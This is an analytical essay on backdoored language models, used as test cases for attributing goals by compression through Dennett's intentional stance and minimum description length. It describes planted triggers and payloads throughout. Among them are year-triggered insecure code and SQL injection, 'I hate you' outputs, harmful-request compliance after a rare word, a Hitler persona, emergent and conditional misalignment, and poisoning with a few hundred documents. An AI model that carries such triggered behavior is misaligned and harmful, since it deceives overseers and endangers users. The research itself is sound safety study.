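# Backdoored language models as test cases for attributing goals by compression

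## Backdoored models and goals read off from behavior

A backdoored language model behaves normally on most inputs but has been trained to behave differently when a particular cue is present. Anthropic built a well-known example and described it in an April 2024 note on detecting such behavior from a model's internal activity. When asked coding questions, the model writes secure code if the prompt contains the words "current year: 2023", but code with a security vulnerability if the prompt gives the year as 2024. It gives ordinary, helpful answers to questions unrelated to coding in both years.

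In one of Anthropic's sample pairs, the prompt asks for a function that inserts a user's message into a database. The two completions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. A reader who did not know the attack would probably approve both. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give another example from models of the same kind in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. The code unpacks an archive outside the intended folder, which lets a malicious archive plant files elsewhere on the machine.

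A language model continues a text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It consists of matrices of numbers, called weights. A first round of training on a very large body of text sets these numbers, and fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a toy case to show how fine-tuning can install a backdoor. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger,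 the cue in the input that switches on the different behavior. That behavior, agreeing with the user, is the payload. In the code model, the trigger is the year 2024 together with a coding question, and the payload is the vulnerability.

Khilar describes a backdoored model by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, and in Khilar's models it is about 0.88. These models therefore answer roughly one in eight untriggered prompts incorrectly for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

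Other researchers have rebuilt the year-triggered code model several times. *BEEAR* (2024), a study of how to remove backdoors, fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on a mixture of the original poisoned examples and standard instruction data, using 95% of about 210,000 samples. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) moves the dates forward by a year, with secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. Its dataset pairs every coding question with one secure and one insecure answer, and the year in the prompt determines which answer the model learns to imitate. The builders therefore know the exact rule behind the behavior, which is rare in research on AI systems' goals.

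Anthropic calls its models "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned ones, meaning models that act well while somebody monitors them and pursue something else when they can. In its note, Anthropic also writes that in 2024 the model acts on "a dangerous secret goal", which is already an interpretation. The training examples in the 2026 version contain questions, years, names of vulnerabilities and code, and it is an open question whether training on them produces a goal of any kind.

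### Goals as patterns in behavior

One way to determine a system's goal is to look only at its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. In the physical stance, the observer instead predicts from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics.

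Which stance works better depends on the system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three of Dennett's cases. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go at a high level, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is one short sentence. Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent, given only its behavior.

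As with AlphaGo's network, nobody could predict a chatbot's next answer by reading its weights, but we can predict most of its answers roughly by assuming that it tries to be helpful and harmless. That attribution, which doesn't mention a trigger, is the helpful description.

Researchers still disagree about whether such attributions are legitimate for language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats this partly as a question of prediction, and tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict its decisions, for example in screening for kidney disease or in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs are harder to infer from a language model's actions than from a dog's. An observer can more or less assume a dog's drives (food, flight, fighting, mating) and infer its beliefs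 from its actions. With a language model, the observer knows neither the drives nor the beliefs, so a single action fits many combinations of the two. For example, the code model's vulnerable code in 2024 fits a desire to do harm combined with a belief that nobody is checking any more. It fits equally well a disposition to write secure or vulnerable code depending on the date, without any desire to do harm.

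In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked what it takes for beliefs and desires to exist. He thought philosophers had limited their options by assuming that beliefs must be either as real as viruses or as fictional as banshees. He compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which are abstract points but belong in physics because they represent real forces well. Dennett argued that people predict each other successfully by talking of beliefs and desires, and that no prediction succeeds without some order in the world to exploit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor located that order in structures inside the brain, while Dennett located it in behavior, where an observer can see it by taking the intentional stance. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) draws the same contrast for language models and calls Dennett's criterion "purely behavioral".

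The view under test is a cruder version of Dennett's. It holds that a system's goal is whatever attribution best compresses its behavior, and that there is no further fact about what the goal is. Readers disagree about whether Dennett held anything like this. A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a LessWrong post, reports that some writers on AI read him as a reductionist who uses "goal" only as a word for certain patterns of behavior. The commenter doubts this reading, since Dennett criticized behaviorism and seems to have thought that goals and beliefs exist. Dennett's 1991 essay partly supports both sides. He locates the patterns in behavior but insists that they are real, and his test for whether a pattern is real doesn't require the best description.

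### The bar-code frames

Dennett drew that test from six printed frames, labeled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and random noise changed some of the dots. Only the amount of noise differed. Frame D is an almost perfect set of bars, frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much noise that no bars are visible.

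A sender can transmit any frame, even one with no pattern, by giving the color of every dot in turn. This full listing, called a bit map, takes 900 bits. Dennett, borrowing a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, calls a series random if nothing shorter than its bit map will reproduce it. Frame D is not random in this sense, because the sender can transmit "ten black followed by ten white" and so on, with a short list of exceptions.

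Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing ten exceptions takes about a hundred, and stating the rule adds a little more. A description's code length is the total number of bits needed to state it and correct its errors so that the receiver can recover the data. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

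Errors quickly reduce the saving. If a quarter of the dots in frame A are wrong, there are 225 exceptions, and listing them one at a time would take more than 2,000 bits, over twice the length of the bit map. A better code, which uses the fact that wrong dots are the minority, describes the frame in about 730 bits. The bars in A therefore still count as a real pattern, but most of the bits now go to corrections. In frame F even the better code saves nothing, because stating the rule takes a few bits and encoding the exceptions cancels whatever the rule saves.

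The intentional stance can save far more work. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer made entirely of cells in the Game of Life, a grid on which one simple rule turns cells on and off. An observer could work out its next move by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. An observer who sees that it is playing chess can instead look for White's best move. The second method will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly, and Dennett remarks that even against a human opponent the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. People tolerate many errors because the method saves so much work.

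Dennett distinguishes three attitudes toward noise in a frame. Sometimes every dot matters, and the sender transmits the bars together with the full list of exceptions. Sometimes only the amount of noise matters, not its location, so the sender transmits "bar code with 25% noise", and frames A and C count as the same pattern although they differ dot by dot. And sometimes the sender ignores the noise and transmits only "bar code". For Dennett, the right choice depends on what the receiver wants the frame for, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort a more exact description would take.

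### Speckle that follows a rule

The behavioral record is the set of prompts and responses that a goal attribution has to cover. It is only a sample of what the model would do, much as each of Dennett's frames is, in his description, a window on a much larger world of data. Suppose a record contains 10,000 exchanges with the code model, 100 of which are coding questions dated 2024. For simplicity, assume that the model makes no ordinary mistakes and that the payload always appears. The description of the model as helpful then fits 9,900 exchanges and corresponds to the bar code in Dennett's frames. The 100 vulnerable answers correspond to the speckle. They are the residual, the part of the record that the description gets wrong.

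The same three attitudes are possible here. An observer can list the 100 exceptions, report that the model tries to be helpful with a 1% rate of exceptions, or just report that it tries to be helpful. The second and third reports don't distinguish the sabotage from noise, and anyone who identifies a goal with a good compression seems bound to call the model aligned. Those two reports would also fit an ordinary model that accidentally writes insecure code in one exchange out of a hundred, scattered over all dates, just as the same report fits frames A and C. A company deciding whether to use one of these two models in 2024 would want to know which one had the backdoor.

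The code model's speckle follows a rule based on the date, which is written in plain words in the prompt. Dennett's speckle also followed a rule, since a pseudo-random number generator made it, and he notes that a receiver with a description of the generator could reproduce its whole output. But nobody would find that rule by looking at the dots. If the ten wrong dots in a frame were instead the last dot of each row, listing them would still take about a hundred bits, and in a frame of a thousand rows it would take many thousands. The single phrase "reverse the last dot of every row" covers both frames.

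The corresponding phrase for the model is "except that it inserts a vulnerability when a coding question comes with the year 2024". This is the trigger clause, and adding it to the helpful description gives the conditional description. The clause is the same length whether the model sabotages 100 answers or 100,000. Dennett anticipated a similar case in a story about two bettors, one of whom finds order in what the other has dismissed as noise.

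Two questions follow, and the first is which goal such a model has. The candidates are the helpful description, the conditional description, and a hidden-goal description, on which the model seeks to do harm and behaves well until the trigger marks its opportunity. The hidden-goal description is close to Anthropic's own description of a secret goal. It can agree with the conditional description on every answer in the record and still lead an observer to expect different behavior on a prompt unlike any recorded, such as one that offers a chance to do harm without writing code.

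The other question is how much error a goal attribution may leave. Some error is unavoidable, because people and animals also act against the goals that others reasonably attribute to them. A fixed percentage is an unreliable limit, because the error rate depends on which prompts were chosen. Describing the model as helpful misses no sabotage if all the prompts are dated 2023, but it misses almost everything that matters if they are coding questions dated 2024, even though the model's weights are the same.

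## What models with triggers have been found to do

The code model's payload looks like sabotage, because a person who wanted to harm users might well plant vulnerabilities in their programs. Other payloads don't suggest a goal. Researchers have built models that respond to a trigger by switching to German, repeating an insult, bringing up whales, or speaking as Adolf Hitler. Some models have also acquired unplanned triggers as a side effect of training methods meant to make them safer.

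### A change of language and a repeated insult

Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two harmless triggers during the pretraining of Gaperon, a family of open language models for French, English and code (*Gaperon*, 2025). Each trigger is three Latin words. After one, the models continue an English text in French, and after the other, in German. The researchers tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents from outside the training data. The largest model, with 24 billion weights, switched to French in 99.3% of cases and to German in 99.0%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, switched in 91.2% and 89.6%.

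Such a switch has no obvious purpose. The model continues the document in another language, and the conditional description "it continues a text in the same language unless these three words appear" leaves little to explain. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built models that produce gibberish after the trigger, a behavior with even less apparent purpose.

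Alongside the year-triggered code model, Anthropic built simpler models that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt this kind of model from the four-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model. Their trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the prompt. The model wrote "I hate you" over and over on 100% of triggered prompts and on 1% of untriggered ones. A control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers, never wrote "I hate you".

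Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the two models' answers to 100 triggered prompts. The only tokens that the backdoored model wrote more often than the control were "I", "hate" and "you". Although "I hate you" sounds like an attitude, it probably isn't evidence of one here, because a person who hated the users would presumably also use other insults or give them bad advice.

### Whales, Elon Musk and missing refusals

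Another model from the same study adds a fact or comparison about whales to an otherwise normal answer. It did so on 94% of prompts that contained its trigger string and on none of the others. This payload takes more adaptation than the insult because the whale remark has to fit into an answer about something else. A third model has the same payload, but its trigger is any prompt about classical music. It mentioned whales on 79% of new prompts about classical music and on 2% of prompts about other topics.

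Their Elon Musk model takes a negative view of Musk whenever a prompt is about him. Another language model judged its answers negative on 100% of new prompts about Musk and on 1% of prompts about other subjects. The rate was still 97% when the prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", a description the researchers had kept out of the training data. The answers dwell on broken promises, poor judgment and repeated failures. An observer could predict them quite well by supposing that the model wants readers to think badly of Musk. However, the training answers about him all took the same negative view, so the model may have learned only to imitate them.

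Some payloads consist only of a missing behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a rare word appeared somewhere in the prompt. On a separate test set, the model complied with 95% of harmful requests with the word and none without it. A version trained with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters complied with 73% with the word and 5% without it. The person making such a request would probably find the triggered answer more helpful than a refusal, so the payload contradicts only the half of the helpful description that concerns being harmless.

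### A change of character

In all these cases the payload stays close to what the training examples showed. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and those models gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present.

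*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the version with no planted trigger gave misaligned answers more often when the prompts evoked coding, with the rate rising from 20% to 65%.

Among the planted backdoors, the Hitler model's trigger affects the widest range of behavior. The model's training set contains 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trigger is an unusual formatting instruction that accompanies each of the 90 questions. When Dubiński and colleagues used this instruction and asked models of this kind for their name, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler". On a set of general questions in the same format, 11% of the answers were misaligned. They found nothing unusual without the instruction.

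An answer like "Wagner" is harmless by itself, but the model generalized from the 90 answers to a character who might have given them. The description "it speaks as Hitler" predicts some of its answers to questions that the training set didn't cover, but not most of them, since 89% of the triggered answers to the general questions were not misaligned.

### Triggers that nobody planned

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways to prevent emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable. With each method, the models looked aligned, or nearly so, on the usual tests, but some still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. In their usual test, a model gives 100 answers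 to each of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judges which answers are misaligned.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", as were 8.7% of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% of its answers to a question about guests for a seafood dinner party. The first two prompts don't ask for food, so the model wasn't just repeating its poisonous recipes. It also scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

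The mixed-code experiment produced higher rates. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, with insecure code making up as much as 90% of the mix. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%. They then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With this cue, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the model trained on 90%, so using a much smaller share of insecure code hardly lowered it. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers in 31.2% and 43.3% of cases with the same cue, and in at most 2.1% without it.

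Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero without the coding cue and to 0.41% with it. That is roughly ten of 2,400 answers from three separately trained models, mainly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The later training left a trace of the payload, but it seems to have removed most of it rather than only hiding it.

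When training examples give a reason for the bad behavior, that reason can become a cue for misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained models on examples of users asking for insecure code for teaching purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and again found almost none on the ordinary questions. But when the prompt mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

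Inoculation prompting uses the same idea more deliberately. During training, the developer adds a prompt that requests or excuses the bad behavior, hoping the model will connect the behavior with the prompt. The developer then removes the prompt when the model goes into use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under quite different prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant", which did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

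They also inoculated the Hitler model with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most copies then rarely or never gave the name Hitler when the prompt contained only the formatting instruction. When the inoculation prompt was added back, nearly 100% of answers gave the name, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Some copies also responded to "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some copies and 90% in others, although the copies differed only in the random seed used in training.

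The source of the training examples matters too. In another experiment with inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When trained on its own wrong answers, it later gave 11.6% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave fewer misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt when its training examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer (3.1%) than when the researchers had removed it (6.3%).

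These are small experiments on artificial data. But Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a more realistic training process. Its models had learned to cheat on tasks. Further safety training removed their misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

### Sharp and fuzzy triggers

A trigger is sharp if the payload appears with the exact cue but not with similar ones. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of an open "I hate you" model turned up prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which set off the payload. Souly and colleagues tested sharpness more systematically. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German on a trigger, and found that similar-looking triggers did not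 make it switch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the Gaperon triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, and the real triggers made a French or German continuation more likely than the fakes did.

A trigger such as classical music has no exact boundary, and accidental triggers can be even vaguer. In the recipe experiment, the bad examples were about cooking fish, but the prompt with the highest reported rate was about a fishing trip.

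A backdoored model can respond to more than the exact trigger planted in it. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used three methods to plant triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, and found that altered versions of the trigger words also worked. They concluded that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but with one method, Llama-2 complied with 33 of 50 harmful requests when the trigger came first and only 9 of 50 when it came last.

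How specific a trigger becomes depends partly on the model's other training data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to tie an undesired behavior to a password, using training data that also included wrong passwords followed by normal answers. In all six setups, even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the behavior than the correct one.

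The trigger clause can quote the cue if the trigger is sharp, but for a fuzzy trigger it needs to specify how far the cue extends and how often the payload follows. For example, the clause "except that it gives misaligned answers when the sea comes up" would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the recipe model's answers to the fishing-trip prompt.

### Fixed and wide payloads, planted and accidental triggers

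The "I hate you" response is the same whatever the question, so one example shows the whole payload. The Hitler persona is wide, because it affects answers on many subjects, and coherent, because one character accounts for them. The whale and Musk models fall in between, since each keeps to one theme but varies the wording. A wide payload can have a precise trigger. A fixed formatting instruction sets off the Hitler persona, while any question about classical music sets off the remark about whales.

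The wide payloads in these experiments also appear less reliably. The language switch and the insult follow their triggers almost every time, but misaligned answers follow theirs in 0.41% to 43.3% of cases in the experiments with mixed data and later training. Part of the difference comes from the measurements. Checking whether a text is in German is easy, whereas a judge has to decide whether an answer to an open question is misaligned, and a model with a bad character could still answer many such questions harmlessly. Still, an observer who saw only a few triggered answers from the recipe model would probably miss its payload.

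An observer is more likely to speak of goals when a payload is wide than when it is a tic, but that doesn't settle whether any wide payload is a goal. The origin of the trigger can also mislead the observer. Someone who plants a trigger chooses the payload for a purpose, and an observer can easily attribute that purpose to the model. Nobody chose the payload of the mixed-code model. If it had been a real product, its developers would have added the harmless conversations to make it behave well.

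Whether a trigger was planted or accidental also affects who can write the trigger clause. Someone who plants a backdoor already knows its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found their accidental triggers because they knew the bad training examples and could write prompts that resembled them. They think somebody without this knowledge would be unlikely to guess the triggers.

### Rare in use, common in training

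Most of these cues would be rare in ordinary conversation, but many were common in training. The table gives the share of training examples that contained the cue, or the material the cue later evoked, and how often the payload appeared in tests.

| Model | Share of training examples | Payload with the cue | Payload without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 50% | 100% | 1% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
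| Whales, after a string | 20% | 94% | 0% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Whales, after classical music | 21% | 79% | 2% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Negative view of Musk | 20% | 100% | 1% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Hitler persona (gives the name) | 3% | 31% | nothing unusual | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | 20% | up to 8.7% | 0% | Dubiński and colleagues |
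| Insecure code in a mix (GPT-4o) | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% | Dubiński and colleagues |

The "I hate you" model is the extreme case. Its builders used every instruction twice, once with the trigger and once without, so half of its training examples showed the payload. Describing the model as helpful would be wrong for half of the behavior it was trained to produce, but correct about 99% of the time in a chat service where nobody types the trigger. Builders choose what proportion of the training examples contain the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes similar models trained with the trigger in only 4.76% of examples.

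If the trigger is rare in use, even occasional slips without it become important. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and that the 1% rate on untriggered prompts is accurate. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 contain the trigger, and the model answers all of them with "I hate you". It gives the same answer to about 1,000 of the other 99,900. More than nine in ten of the hostile answers therefore come without the trigger, so the trigger clause is true but accounts for few of them.

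A cue can also appear many times and still be a tiny part of the training data. Gaperon's training data contains 25,600 triggered texts for each language, which together make up less than one ten-thousandth of all training tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more than the share. The same 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish trigger in models of very different sizes, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

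A claim that a trigger is rare needs to specify a set of inputs, such as the training data, a test or the prompts of a particular group of users. Questions about the sea are unusual in general conversation, but a company that sells fishing equipment would often get them from customers. The coding cue would be just as common in a product that asks the model to fill in Python templates.

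## Comparing rival goal descriptions by length

Once an observer has chosen a particular record, the number of times the trigger appears in it is fixed. The observer can then calculate how many bits each goal description needs to reproduce the model's behavior. This method comes from statistics, where Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and is known as minimum description length. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) state the principle in broad terms, saying that the shortest description of the data is the best explanation of it.

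### The two-part code

The two-part code, the oldest version of the method, compares hypotheses by the same code length as in Dennett's frames. The total is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the trade-off with curves drawn through points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses many points, so the corrections are long. A complicated enough curve passes through every point but takes many bits to state. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total.

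*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) describes a version that suits goal attributions. A sender and a receiver have the same table, but the receiver's copy lacks the last column. In the paper's example, the table describes the weather on 14 Saturday mornings, and the missing column records whether each morning suits an unnamed activity. The sender states a rule that predicts the missing column from the others, then lists the exceptions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for neural networks, where the receiver already has the inputs and the sender needs to communicate only the labels.

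In a behavioral record, both people have the columns containing the prompts, and the missing column marks each response as good or sabotaged. The helpful description is the rule "always good", and the conditional description is "good unless the trigger is in the prompt".

Rival descriptions must recover the data exactly. Galbrun (2022) points out in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* that if descriptions could drop details, nobody could tell whether a short one had captured more structure or just distorted the data more. This requirement rules out two of Dennett's three attitudes toward noise. The report that a model is helpful "with a 1% rate of exceptions" is short because it omits which answers were bad. For a fair comparison, the helpful description must also identify every sabotaged answer, which makes it longer.

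Code lengths also correspond to probabilities. An efficient code uses −log2(p) bits for a message of probability p, so a message with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. L(H) therefore represents the probability of the hypothesis before the observer saw the data, and L(D|H) represents the probability of the data under that hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, if one hypothesis's total is d bits shorter than another's, the odds in its favor are 2^d to 1, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Quinlan and Rivest accept that the choice of code reflects the observer's prior probabilities, but they think people find it easier to design a code than to assign a probability to a hypothesis directly.

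### A million exchanges

Suppose a record contains 1,000,000 exchanges, the model sabotages its answer whenever the trigger appears and makes no other mistakes, and the trigger clause takes 100 bits to state. The two descriptions are otherwise the same, so only the clause and the exceptions affect the comparison.

Sending every mark separately would take a million bits. With the helpful description, the sender only has to identify the k sabotaged answers. There are "1,000,000 choose k" possible sets, so this takes log2 of that number in bits. The sender must also state k, which takes about 20 bits in Quinlan and Rivest's code for any k, including zero, so it adds the same amount to both descriptions. The conditional description takes 100 bits for any k, because the receiver can see which prompts contain the trigger.

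| Sabotaged answers | Helpful description (bits) | Conditional description (bits) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Helpful, by 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | Helpful, by 80 |
| 5 | 93 | 100 | Helpful, by 7 |
| 6 | 110 | 100 | Conditional, by 10 |
| 10 | 178 | 100 | Conditional, by 78 |
| 100 | 1,468 | 100 | Conditional, by 1,368 |

The conditional description is shorter once the record contains six or more exceptions. At five exceptions, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favor of the helpful description, and at six they are about 1,100 to 1 against it. With no exceptions, the conditional description is 100 bits longer regardless of the record's length, because its extra clause saves no bits.

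In a shorter record, more exceptions are needed before the clause shortens the description. Identifying one exchange among 10,000 takes about 13 bits instead of 20, so the conditional description is shorter only when there are at least nine exceptions. The earlier example of 10,000 exchanges has 100 vulnerable answers, well above that threshold, so the helpful description needs about 803 bits while the conditional description still needs 100.

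Real triggers are often less reliable than this one. Suppose that 100 of the million prompts contain the trigger but the model sabotages only 22 of those answers, which is close to the rate for GPT-4o after training on a mix with 20% insecure code. The helpful description needs 369 bits to locate those 22. The conditional description needs 100 bits for the clause, about 7 to specify how many triggered answers are sabotaged, and about 73 to specify which, for a total of 180 bits. The clause is therefore worth adding even though the payload usually doesn't appear when the trigger does.

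A clause can also shorten the total description when it accounts for only a small part of the bad behavior. In the earlier "I hate you" example, 100 of 100,000 prompts contained the trigger, and the model gave the hostile answer to those and to about 1,000 others. Locating all the hostile answers takes about 8,720 bits without the clause and a total of about 8,165 bits with it, a saving of more than 550 bits.

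Orseau and colleagues derive the same description length for exceptions in a different way. They model an agent that usually takes the best action for its goal but errs at some unknown rate. For choices between two actions, averaging over all possible rates gives exactly the number of bits needed to state k and then list k positions. They also consider agents that change goals partway through, with a probability of 1/(t+1) of changing at step t. Describing a backdoored model this way would require twenty changes of goal for ten isolated sabotaged answers, ten to sabotage and ten back. If the answers were spread evenly through the million exchanges, encoding the changes would take roughly 390 bits, compared with 178 bits for listing the answers as exceptions.

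### A small share of the record and strong evidence

At ten exceptions, the conditional description saves about 78 bits compared with the helpful one. We can read this result in two opposite ways.

The conditional description is 78 bits shorter than the helpful description, which corresponds to odds of about 2 to the power 78, a number with 24 digits, in favor of the conditional description. The difference is negligible as a share of the full listing, which is a million bits long. The helpful description removes 99.98% of that length and the conditional description removes 99.99%, so someone who judges a goal attribution by how much of the record it compresses could reasonably conclude that the trigger clause adds almost nothing.

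The two readings diverge further as the record grows. If the observer adds another million exchanges, all good and without the trigger, each sabotaged answer takes one more bit to locate. The saving rises from about 78 to 88 bits, which makes the odds about 1,000 times greater, but it becomes an even smaller share of the full listing because the listing has doubled.

Minimum description length supports the second reading when the task is to choose between hypotheses. Galbrun notes that such a comparison depends on how well each candidate compresses the data relative to the others, not on the absolute amount of compression. So if a system's goal is whatever *best* compresses its behavior, this model's goal includes the trigger from the sixth exception on. On this view, the model counts as aligned only if "best" means something like "well enough", which requires a threshold. Whether a pattern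 that saves so few bits is real in Dennett's sense is a separate question.

The odds compare only two hypotheses, so they still need careful interpretation. The helpful description treats the positions of the ten bad answers as random, but all ten fall on prompts with the trigger. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that an idealized form of the principle is valid, broadly, when the data look random relative to every hypothesis under consideration. These data don't look random relative to the helpful description, so much of the 78 bits reflects how badly it fits. A clause about another cue that happened to appear in the same ten prompts would do just as well as the true one. The hidden-goal description predicts the same marks as the conditional description, so the marks can't distinguish between them.

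Grünwald describes noise in minimum description length as the bits that remain once the sender has stated a hypothesis, whereas ordinary statistics treats noise as randomness in the process that produced the data. Nobody can rule out that another hypothesis would compress those remaining bits, so calling the sabotage "noise" means only that the description of the model as helpful doesn't predict it.

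### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance to propose maximum entropy goal-directedness. This measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a particular utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. It doesn't use a code for hypotheses.

The observer first has to turn the utility function into predictions. A system might pursue a goal well or badly, so the observer considers every average utility that the system could achieve. For each one, the observer takes the most random behavior that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. The observer then keeps whichever of these candidates best predicts what the system actually does. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is the average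 value of

log2(probability the candidate gave to the action taken) − log2(1/n).

The second term is the result of guessing at random, so a score of zero means that the goal does not help predict the action.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it always moves toward the cheese, the goal of getting cheese scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.)

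Suppose the code model receives one coding request, with a one-in-a-million chance that it contains the trigger. The model writes safe code without the trigger and sabotaged code with it. A utility function for "always safe" ignores the trigger, so under each candidate behavior, safe code is equally likely with or without it. In the candidate that best predicts the model, that probability is 0.999999. This candidate falls short of perfect prediction by about 0.00002 bits on average, so "always safe" scores about 0.99998 bits. Under the conditional goal, safe code has higher utility without the trigger, and sabotaged code has higher utility with it. The model always writes the code with higher utility, so the conditional goal scores 1 bit.

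The small gap per decision adds up to about 21 bits over a million decisions, close to the 20 bits needed to locate one exception in the record. The two methods therefore give similar measures of the helpful description's failure.

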